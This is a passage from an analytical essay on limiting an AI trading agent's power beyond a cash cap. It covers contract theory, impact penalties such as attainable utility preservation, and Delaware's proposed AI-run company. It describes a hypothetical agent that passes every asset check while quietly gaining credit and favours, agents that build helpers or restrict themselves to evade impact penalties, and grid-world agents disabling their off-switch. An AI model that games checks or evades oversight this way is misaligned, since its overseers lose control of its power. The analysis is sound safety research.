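This cap left candidates unequal. Avis and colleagues estimate that even if all the candidates in a town spent the same amount, the sitting mayor would be the most likely to win. A mayor has a familiar name and a record in office, and the electoral court had no way to enter either in the accounts.

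### Contracts that can't list everything

Another argument against foresight is based on treating an AI's instructions as a contract. A *complete contract* would specify what the agent should do in every possible situation. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that for a language model, this would mean defining the right reward for every possible pair of input and output. The paper argues that this is infeasible because real situations are too varied to list, and because people's values are hard to translate into a reward even for situations designers can list.

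Contracts between people have gaps too, but law and custom fill many of them. An employee told by her employer to keep no more than $100,000 in stock would normally understand that she shouldn't have a friend hold another $400,000 for her. If she did, a court might find that she had breached a duty of loyalty that wasn't written in her contract. An agent that understood and cared about such expectations would need far fewer rules, but the designer would then be relying more on the agent's judgement than on the cap.

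In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson conclude that the large economic literature on principals and agents can't settle how much a principal can foresee. Most models in that literature assume that the principal already knows every action open to the agent. After an extensive search, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent.

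The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that real employers are often unaware of what their staff could do. He argued that if models that ignored this were missing a large part of the problem, economists would have had good reason to build better ones. His point is somewhat persuasive for a shopkeeping agent. Employers deal with tricks they didn't foresee by firing people and changing the rules afterwards, and a company can do the same with an agent it can still switch off. The point is less persuasive for a safety cap meant to hold against an agent more capable than its principal, because the company may get no chance to correct its first mistake.

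### Foreseeing payoffs instead of events

Maskin and Tirole (1999) prove in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* that, under certain conditions, the parties to a contract lose nothing by being unable to describe future events in advance. They need only know how well off each of them might end up and how likely each result is, and they can fill in the details later.

For instance, a buyer may want a product that nobody can describe yet. The right one will be worth $1,000 to her, and a wrong one will be worth nothing. The contract lets the seller describe a product later, which the buyer can accept for $1,000 or reject and pay nothing. The seller therefore has every reason to offer the right product, although neither of them could have named it at the start. The trading agent's company could likewise let the agent propose any deal and approve only those the company liked.

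Each side may have a reason to lie about what something is worth, so Maskin and Tirole add a way to challenge false statements. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, gives a simpler version, which we can apply to a landlord's promise to offer the agent the next free storage bay:

1. The agent has to state what the promise is worth to it, and says $5,000.
2. If the company challenges this, the agent pays a fine. It then chooses between giving up the promise and paying $10,000 to keep it.
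3. If the promise really is worth $5,000, the agent gives it up. The challenge has failed, and the company pays an outsider twice the fine.
4. If the promise is worth $30,000, the agent pays to keep it, which exposes the lie.

An agent that expects this will state the true value from the start. In theory, the company could then put a figure on a kind of power that seemed impossible to measure.

In practice, the company would need to know the promise's value already. The theory assumes that both parties know it by the time of the challenge and that only the court doesn't. The trading agent's company controls the agent and doesn't need to convince a court, so its only difficulty is finding out the value.

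The measurement also works only if the agent values money. An agent that has to get rid of $10,000 before the month-end check loses nothing by paying that much for a promise it hardly values. The cap therefore makes the measurement unreliable, and the company would have to set its fines and prices in something the agent still wanted.

A third difficulty comes from the theorem's exceptions. Maskin and Tirole imagine a worker whose widgets vary in quality partly by luck. The widgets are blue if she worked hard and red if she didn't. Neither side cares about the colour once the widget exists, so no later procedure can get them to reveal it. The contract can use the colour only if somebody thought to mention it in advance. Maskin and Tirole note that their theorem therefore doesn't cover the standard model of a principal paying for effort it can't observe. A company that wants to reward restraint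 in an agent is in much the same position, because the signs of restraint may be details that nobody thought to specify.

The parties must also be unable to renegotiate, or must dislike risk. Otherwise they could agree to share the fine just before paying it to the outsider, which would weaken the penalty. In *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), Oliver Hart and John Moore replied with a model in which contracts really are incomplete. According to Maskin, such models depend on parties who can renegotiate and are indifferent to risk. He would replace the fine with a coin toss between paying a large sum and receiving it. An agent that maximises expected profit wouldn't mind that bet, but an agent that has $100,000 and places no value on any more money would mind a great deal, because it could lose from the toss and couldn't gain.

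*The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2017) tested a mechanism of this type in the laboratory and found that people lied in a substantial number of cases, even when both sides knew exactly what the good was worth. *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021) found that the large fines led people to retaliate against those who had challenged them legitimately. The same paper presents a more robust version that achieved high rates of honesty. AI agents might be less inclined to retaliate, or they might have learned to retaliate from people.

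Maskin concedes that it may be too much to expect real parties to forecast their payoffs. A company might be able to do so for money, since it can estimate how likely it is to lose $50,000 or $250,000. Doing so for influence would be much harder, because the company would have to say how bad it is for an agent to be able to decide which cafés get tea. If it could say that, it could limit or penalise the agent's power directly, without counting assets.

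### A year of permitted steps

A designer who has thought of each route may still miss what several of them do together. Twenty routes, such as trade credit, leases and vetoes, can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The order in which an agent uses them can also matter, since a lender may want to see a good record before it lends.

In a hypothetical example, the trading agent starts the year with $100,000 in cash. It holds only cash at each month-end check and hands its ordinary profits to the company. From January to May, it pays every supplier early and answers every complaint the same day. In May, its bank, impressed by this record, offers it a $150,000 credit line.

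In June the agent pays an importer $6,000 for an option to buy a shipment of tea for $200,000 by the end of September. The contract doesn't allow the agent to resell the option, and no customer will pay before the tea arrives. The agent has $94,000 left, so it can use the option only by drawing on its credit line, which brings the total it can raise to $244,000.

By September the shipment would sell for $240,000. The agent borrows $110,000 from the bank, adds $90,000 of its own and buys the tea. It sells the whole shipment 17 days later and repays the bank with about $400 in interest, which leaves it with $133,600. It has to get rid of $33,600 before the check on the 30th.

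The agent gives ten cafés $1,500 each off their bills, puts $10,000 towards the landlord's new loading ramp, and pays $8,600 for a supplier's drying shed. It asks for nothing in return. The landlord offers it first choice of the next free bay, and the supplier says she will look after it in a shortage. In December the bank doubles the agent's credit line to $300,000 because it repaid the September loan quickly.

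| Check | Counted assets | What the agent has gained since the previous row | Most it could spend at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | $100,000 | | $100,000 |
| 31 May | $100,000 | A $150,000 credit line | $250,000 |
| 30 June | $94,000 | The right to buy a shipment for $200,000 | $244,000 |
| 30 September | $100,000 | Two promises and the goodwill of ten cafés | $250,000 |
| 31 December | $100,000 | Another $150,000 of credit | $400,000 |

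The agent passes all twelve checks, and a manager who looked at each step separately might have approved them all. Paying early is good conduct, a credit line looks like a sensible reserve, an option costing $6,000 looks like a small bet, and the discounts look like good customer service. The last column leaves out the two promises and the cafés' goodwill, which increase what the agent can get done but not what it can spend.

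The company could still have stopped this sequence by refusing the credit line in May. Without credit, the agent could not have used the option and would have had no September profit to spend on favours. A designer can prevent many combinations without foreseeing each one if they share a part that the company can remove. Credit is a good candidate because it is the easiest route to see and to price. If refused credit, the agent might look for a substitute, such as a hotel chain willing to pay in advance.

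Valuing each item in the ledger separately and adding up the results doesn't work when the items depend on each other. Leaving aside the interest and the price of the option, the agent made $40,000 on the tea. It would have made nothing without the credit line. It would also have made nothing without the option, because it would have had to buy the tea at the market price. Each item therefore seems to be worth $40,000, for a total of $80,000, twice what the agent earned. Valuing each item by what the agent could have earned with that item alone gives a total of zero.

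Substitutes cause the opposite error. If the agent had two credit lines of $150,000 and needed only one, losing either would cost it nothing. A checker who valued each line by what the agent would lose without it would therefore value both at zero, although losing both would cost the agent the whole $40,000.

To avoid these errors, the company has to compare everything the agent could do with what someone holding only the same $100,000 could do. It can then divide the difference among the items, for example by averaging what each one adds over every order in which the agent could have acquired them. Economists call the result the *Shapley value*. Here it gives $20,000 each to the line and the option, which correctly adds up to $40,000. But it would mislead a manager deciding whether to cancel the line, because canceling it would have cost the agent the full $40,000. It also requires an estimate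 for every combination of items, and twenty items have more than a million combinations.

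## Limiting power directly instead of counting assets

Twenty contracts, promises and credit lines can combine in more than a million ways, so a company can't price every combination its agent might acquire. It could instead give the agent a reason to turn down new power, whatever the source. Some AI researchers have tried to write such a reason into the agent's goal. Some lawyers and economists would limit the agent from outside, through the legal form of the company it runs and the duties of those who deal with it.

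### A penalty on changes in ability

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) penalises an agent for changing what it can do. The designer picks some test goals, which can be unrelated to the agent's job. For each goal, the agent estimates its *attainable value*, the most it could expect to achieve if it pursued only that goal. It makes this estimate twice, once assuming it takes the action it is considering and once assuming it does nothing this turn.

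adjusted reward = reward − λ × (total change in attainable value)/(total attainable value after doing nothing)

The total change adds up the differences for all the test goals, counting gains and losses alike. The number λ sets how heavily this total weighs against the reward for doing the job. With a single test goal, this is the formula at the start of Turner's *Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), a post on the website TurnTrout.

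Suppose the trading agent has $100,000 in cash, and a bank offers it a $400,000 credit line that it must accept by tonight. The designer has chosen three purchases as test goals, each worth 1 if achieved and 0 if not, so the attainable value for each goal is the agent's best chance of achieving it. Without the credit line, the agent could make the two larger purchases only if a customer happened to pay in advance.

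| Test goal | Best chance after doing nothing | Best chance after opening the line | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy an $80,000 shipment of tea | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Buy a $250,000 shipment of tea | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Buy a $400,000 shipment of coffee | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Total | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The penalty is λ × 1.2/1.2, or λ. If λ is 0.5 and the credit line would add 0.3 to the agent's reward from its ordinary work, opening the line lowers its total reward by 0.2 compared with doing nothing, so the agent doesn't open it. Its counted assets would be $100,000 whether or not it opened the line.

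The designer didn't have to think of credit beforehand. The same sum would penalise the agent for gaining an option, a good reputation or a landlord's promise, provided that the agent foresees what each would let it do and the test goals are varied enough to reflect it. If the test goals were three goals about buying shipments, for example, the sum would not count a veto over the sale of a supplier.

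The formula also penalises ordinary work. An agent that spends $60,000 on tea for a regular customer can no longer afford the $80,000 shipment, and the formula penalises that loss just as it would a gain. The formula can miss a real gain in power, too. If the bank's offer stayed open, an agent that did nothing today could still accept tomorrow, so its best chances would be almost the same in both columns and the penalty would be close to zero.

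### Tests in small worlds

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested the method in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), in five grid worlds, each a few squares across. In one, the agent could push a box into a corner and never get it out. In another, it could disable its own off-switch. With randomly generated test goals, an agent that planned ahead using AUP avoided the unwanted side effect in all five. A version that learned by trial and error still disabled the off-switch when λ was 1 or less.

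A follow-up, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), tested the method in SafeLife, a game with patterns of cells that grow, move and die. The agent needed only one randomly generated test goal to avoid many side effects while still completing its task. In both projects, a computer could estimate attainable values by playing the same small game many times. A company can't replay its market that way, and none of these agents dealt with money or people.

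AUP has since become part of larger designs. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an agent five goals in strict order of priority: obeying people, preserving their access to the off-switch, telling the truth, keeping its impact low (measured by a version of AUP), and doing its task. An agent built this way would give up profit to keep its impact low, so the designer wouldn't have to find the right λ for each deal.

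Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham take almost the opposite approach in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). Their agent tries to increase people's power to pursue a wide variety of goals, giving extra weight to people who have little power. It would have a reason to refuse a supplier's promise to serve it first in a shortage, because the promise leaves the supplier's nine other customers with fewer options. But the agent would need a good model of what all those people could do, which is harder to build than a model of its own abilities.

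### A helper that the penalty does not cover

AUP measures what the agent itself can do, so the agent can escape the penalty by giving power to a helper, as Armstrong shows in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*.

In Armstrong's grid world, the agent earns its reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The test goal is to reach a red button, and in one version the agent is penalized whenever it could get there sooner than it could have from its starting square. A short corridor to the blue button passes close to the red one, so to avoid the penalty the agent has to take a long, winding route itself. But it can also build a second robot from nearby parts and send it down the short corridor. This causes no penalty, because the agent is still at its starting square and no closer to the red button than before.

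This works only if the agent gives up some control. If it could shout "go south!" and the helper would obey, the agent could get the red button pressed in one turn, and the penalty would apply.

A designer might try to add the helper's abilities to the agent's, but would first have to define what counts as a helper. Armstrong points out that the agent could get the same result by rolling a boulder down the corridor. Nobody can sensibly calculate how well a boulder could pursue the red button if it tried. A robot with a fixed program raises much the same problem, since its program determines its path just as momentum determines the boulder's.

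The only restriction on the helper is that it can't press the red button itself, because the agent could then achieve the test goal just by waiting. A limit on what the agent could do has become a weaker limit on what actually happens. Even this restriction disappears in the version that compares each action with doing nothing for a single turn, as AUP does. In that version, an agent is not penalized while it does nothing, so it can build a helper that waits two turns before acting, then do nothing forever while the helper acts without restriction.

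### Why a rule against losing an ability holds

A rule that forbids the agent to lose an ability works even when there are helpers. The reason is a simple inequality:

agent's ability ≤ ability of the agent and its helper together

Suppose a rule requires the agent's ability to stay at 3 or more. The agent and its helper together must then also have at least 3, so the rule covers both. If a rule instead caps the agent's ability at 5, the two together could have 50.

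Armstrong illustrates the first rule with a helper that has no legs. If the agent gives its own legs to an independent helper, it can no longer reach the red button and is penalized. It can give them to an obedient helper without penalty, because it can then order the helper to go to the button.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues had earlier proposed such a measure, called *relative reachability*, which penalises an agent for making situations harder to reach. It could stop an agent from breaking a vase or selling the only key to a warehouse, but it would not penalise the agent for getting a credit line or a landlord's promise, because neither takes away anything the agent could do before. The designer of an asset cap needs a rule against gaining abilities, and a helper undermines that kind of rule.

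AUP penalises gains and losses alike, so the agent needs a helper that it partly controls, but not enough to raise its measured ability. Armstrong compares this to a person who keeps little cash in their pocket by spending or dropping it, but carries a bank card so they can always withdraw more.

An agent can do something similar without a helper by restricting its own future actions. In the grid world, an agent that makes itself unable to turn while walking can take the short corridor, because it could no longer turn towards the red button. The trading agent could negotiate a credit line that pays only for tea from one importer. If none of the test goals involves that importer's tea, they remain as hard to achieve as before, so the penalty is close to zero even though the agent has all the credit it wanted.

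### Grateful landlords and friendly firms

AUP would penalise the agent for an action that made a landlord grateful enough to rent it any space it asked for. Asking is one of the agent's possible actions, so an accurate estimate of its abilities includes whatever the landlord would agree to. The landlord therefore isn't a helper in Armstrong's sense.

A friendly firm with its own plans comes closer. Suppose the agent must get rid of $30,000 before the month-end check and pays it to a firm whose owner wants the agent's tea business to grow. The owner rents a warehouse for the business and signs up cafés as customers for it, but takes no instructions and would refuse to buy coffee for the agent. The business grows, while the agent's chances on the test goals barely change. The agent used its power when it made the payment, and the firm will then do the same things whatever the agent does, so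 there is little ability left to measure.

People are less reliable helpers than robots. Armstrong's agent can program its helper to keep the measured ability exactly level, but the trading agent can't stop the firm's owner from losing interest, keeping the money or one day agreeing to buy coffee. But the firm already exists, and businesses have allies for ordinary reasons, so a manager would have little reason for suspicion. Armstrong's argument proves that the loophole exists, but not that an agent trained with such a penalty would find it.

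### Using the agent's own goal as the test

Turner proposed replacing the separate test goals with the agent's own goal. Agents usually gain power to better achieve their goals, so penalizing increases in that ability should remove the incentive to gain power. If the test goal is something else, such as staying switched on, the agent could build a machine that holds it back whenever it starts pursuing staying on for its own sake. Its measured ability to stay on would remain the same while its real power grew. If the test goal is the agent's own goal, the machine would have to hold the agent back from pursuing that goal.

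Turner also made three changes to the formula. The agent pays no penalty for reward it earns immediately, only for improving its prospects. It pays nothing for losing ability. And the designer divides the improvement by what the agent would give up by doing nothing for a turn:

penalty = λ × max(future value after acting − future value after doing nothing, 0)/(best attainable value now − value of doing nothing this turn)

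This deals with the bank offer that stays open. Suppose the agent can expect a profit of $130,000 if it opens the credit line today, and $129,000 if it waits a day. Under the original formula, with profit as the test goal, the penalty is less than 1% of λ, because $1,000 is a small part of $129,000. Under the new formula, the improvement and the loss from waiting are both $1,000, so the penalty is the whole of λ. Selling a crate of tea at a profit incurs no penalty if the sale doesn't improve the agent's prospects.

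The change matters most for an agent that is already nearly certain of achieving its goal. Turner suggests that an agent could get from 50% to 90% of what it wants by being useful and taking simple precautions, but that going from 90% to 99% probably involves taking power from people. An agent that already has a 99% chance of keeping its $100,000 can improve that chance only slightly, so the original formula would barely penalise it for trying.

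In the grid world with the off-switch, the new version disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less, compared with 1 or less before. Turner recommends starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This is safe only if the formula penalises catastrophic plans much more than the most ambitious plan the designer would accept, for example ten times as much.

Armstrong described a way around this version too, though Turner credits someone named Ofer with pointing it out first. Suppose the agent is building a helper that will pursue the agent's own goal. The agent programs the helper to hold it back for a turn before starting work if the helper is finished on time, and to start immediately if it is finished a turn late. The work begins on the same turn either way, so the agent's prospects are the same whether it keeps building or pauses, and it is not penalized.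 Once the helper is running, the agent does nothing and is never penalized. Armstrong argued that an agent can undermine AUP whenever it can add restrictions to its own future actions. Turner "basically" agreed, but thought a better design might solve the problem, since better designs had solved earlier ones.

Turner's version still has a clear advantage for an asset cap, because it covers all four routes without relying on a lucky choice of test goals. Credit, options, a good reputation and promises all raise the profit a trading agent can expect. But so do two years of punctual deliveries, so an agent penalized for every improvement in its prospects would have a reason not to become a better supplier.

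A more basic difficulty is that the designer has to know the agent's goal. Turner's argument assumes they do, because they wrote it as a reward function. Turner later added a note to the post calling this view of reward a misconception. Rewards during training change how a model behaves, but the resulting model doesn't necessarily pursue reward. Training a language model with this penalty might teach it to turn down credit, or to do so only in situations that resemble its training, and the formula can't guarantee either result.

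### Delaware's company run by an AI agent

Legal limits constrain an agent from outside, so they don't require anyone to know what it wants. The most detailed proposal is a draft bill from June 2026, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026). It would create the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, which an AI agent would manage. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) explain in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* that the company could hold property, take on obligations and sue in its own name. Its sole owner, called the member, would have to keep it adequately capitalised. The member would be liable for the company's debts only after failing in that duty or using the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law.

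The capital rule includes two numerical tests. The company's total assets must exceed its liabilities plus a minimum amount that the Secretary of State sets, and its cash must at least equal that minimum. Liabilities include contingent ones, which the company would owe only if something else happened. The table applies both tests to the trading agent, using a made-up minimum of $50,000 and counting the guarantee in full.

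| Position | Total assets | Liabilities | Cash | Passes both tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash only | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 | Yes |
| Cash and an unused $400,000 credit line | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 | Yes |
| Has borrowed $400,000 and bought $440,000 of tea | $500,000 | $400,000 | $60,000 | Yes |
| Has guaranteed a friendly firm's $60,000 debt | $100,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 | No |

The tests require the company to hold a minimum amount of capital, whereas an asset cap limits the assets it can hold. The tests detect promises the agent makes to others but not promises it receives, and only the promises it receives give it power the cap does not count.

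The bill would restrain credit less directly. The member of an AIC would owe the bank nothing for the AIC's loans, so a cautious bank would stop lending at around $100,000 unless the member signed a guarantee.

Contracts are easier to limit directly. According to the law firm Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), each AIC's AI would need to have limits on the AIC's authorised activities encoded in it, check every planned activity against them and keep a detailed log. These limits could exclude options or vetoes, though the capital rule does not require that. The draft also presumes that an AI agent intends the foreseeable consequences of its acts, which would give courts a basis for deciding a dispute over an offer that no person wrote.

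The bill would affect reputation and commitments mainly through its time limits. An AIC would have to finish its test within 24 months and tell every counterparty the expected end date before dealing with them. When customers know when trading will end, a good reputation is worth less as that date approaches, and a landlord has little reason to promise space beyond it. The draft also allows tests only with organisations, not individuals, but a supplier's manager could still feel grateful to the agent or make it a personal promise.

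The bill is not yet law. Fasken reported on 30 November 2026 that it was waiting for the state legislature to return in January 2027. The main objection is to the owner's protection from liability. State representative Frank Burns told Delaware Public Media that this protection would encourage companies to use riskier models (*Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2026). On 26 October, the chair of the US House oversight committee, James Comer, asked the governor for documents because he was concerned that the proposal could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for harm. Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, had told Bloomberg Law in July that the aim was to define who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability, according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*.

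Limited liability helps an asset cap by making banks more cautious about lending to the agent, but it also gives an owner who can't lose more than the company's capital less reason to watch what the agent does. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the lawyer who drafted the bill, told Spotlight Delaware that limited liability is the incentive for companies to take part, so the state can't easily drop it. Fasken says the logs may be poor evidence if the agent can influence what goes into them.

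### The A-corp

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a similar entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, to make clear who is responsible for an AI's actions. People would own it and AIs would run it. Whichever AI manages it would hold a secret digital key and could issue tokens with narrower powers, such as permission to spend up to $100. An action would count as the company's only if it carried a valid key or token.

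The most useful part for a cap designer is a public registry of these permissions. It could record, for example, that an agent may deal in one class of goods but not another, and may commit the company to obligations of up to $10,000. A deal outside those limits would fail automatically, as a card payment does above the card's limit. Suppliers would no longer have to guess what an agent may sign, and a company could limit its total debts and promises as well as its cash.

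This would cover credit and many contracts, but if the limit applied to each deal separately, the agent could still make forty $10,000 deals, for a total of $400,000. The registry would also have to limit the value of the goods the agent has a right to buy, or the agent could still buy a $5,000 option on $200,000 of tea.

The A-corp would increase the power that comes from reputation. Arbel and colleagues want these companies to last and build reputations so that others can trust them. A landlord's informal promise needs no signature from the agent, so the registry wouldn't record it.

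Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that the registry doesn't exist yet, though websites already prove their identity with similar technology, and Wyoming and Tennessee recognise organisations that software governs. They discuss the objection that A-corps would give badly behaved AIs resources to use against people later, and reply that a legal route to wealth makes breaking the law less attractive and that courts could confiscate an A-corp's assets. This may be a good reason to let AIs hold property, but it assumes that they will accumulate it. A designer who wants to keep an agent's influence small would have to add a cap and prevent the agent from using several A-corps at once. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each A-corp to discourage this.

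### Rules for everyone the agent deals with

Both proposals rely on a known owner. Cowen and Pearson (2026), in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, consider agents that nobody can trace to a responsible person or firm, perhaps because the owner has died or is an empty shell company. Nobody can order such an agent to register or hold capital, so Cowen and Pearson look at rules for those who do business with it. A firm that dealt with an unregistered agent might become liable for its actions, and companies that rent out computing power might have to check its registration first. They borrow Mercatus Center researcher Shruti Rajagopalan's comparison of an unregistered agent to a ship without a flag, which every law-abiding port may turn away.

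These rules could cut an unregistered agent off from most lawful credit and contracts, and make firms reluctant to promise it anything. They would restrict a registered agent with an asset cap much less, because its bank and importer would be free to deal with it. Cowen and Pearson concede that capital requirements cover only what counts towards a balance sheet, and that a balance sheet often leaves out much of what an entity stands to lose.

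A capped agent's owner could adapt the idea by asking counterparties to report what they have promised the agent. The bank knows about its credit line and the importer knows about the option, but like Archegos's banks, neither can see the total. A registry that added up these reports would reveal credit, options, vetoes and formal promises, but not how many café owners feel they owe the agent a favour. Wherever the reported promises have a value, their total could be limited.

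The rules on counterparties are further from becoming law than Delaware's bill. Cowen and Pearson call their essay an exploration, not a recommendation, and say the rules would require major changes to liability law and to how companies sell computing power. The main objection is that agents could evade the rules by running on private hardware, using stolen credentials or holding their money in cryptocurrency. Cowen and Pearson therefore expect the rules to catch mainly agents that were "mostly law-abiding to begin with".

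Broughel, a policy writer who responded to the essay, replies that the same is true of identity checks at banks, which governments keep because they improve behaviour somewhat. He also warns that rules on counterparties can be misused. From 2013, the US Justice Department's Operation Choke Point pressured banks to drop payday lenders and other lawful businesses. He argues that such rules are defensible only if legislators pass them openly and aim them at conduct that nobody defends.

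An agent could also pay a person to open an account for it. Cowen and Pearson note that this person might have little money, so anyone the agent harmed would recover little by suing. A capped agent with an honest owner could do the same thing less deliberately if it left its surplus with a friend who buys tea in his own name. If the friend makes his own decisions, he closely resembles the independent helper in Armstrong's grid world. The law could stop him only by applying the same limits to people.
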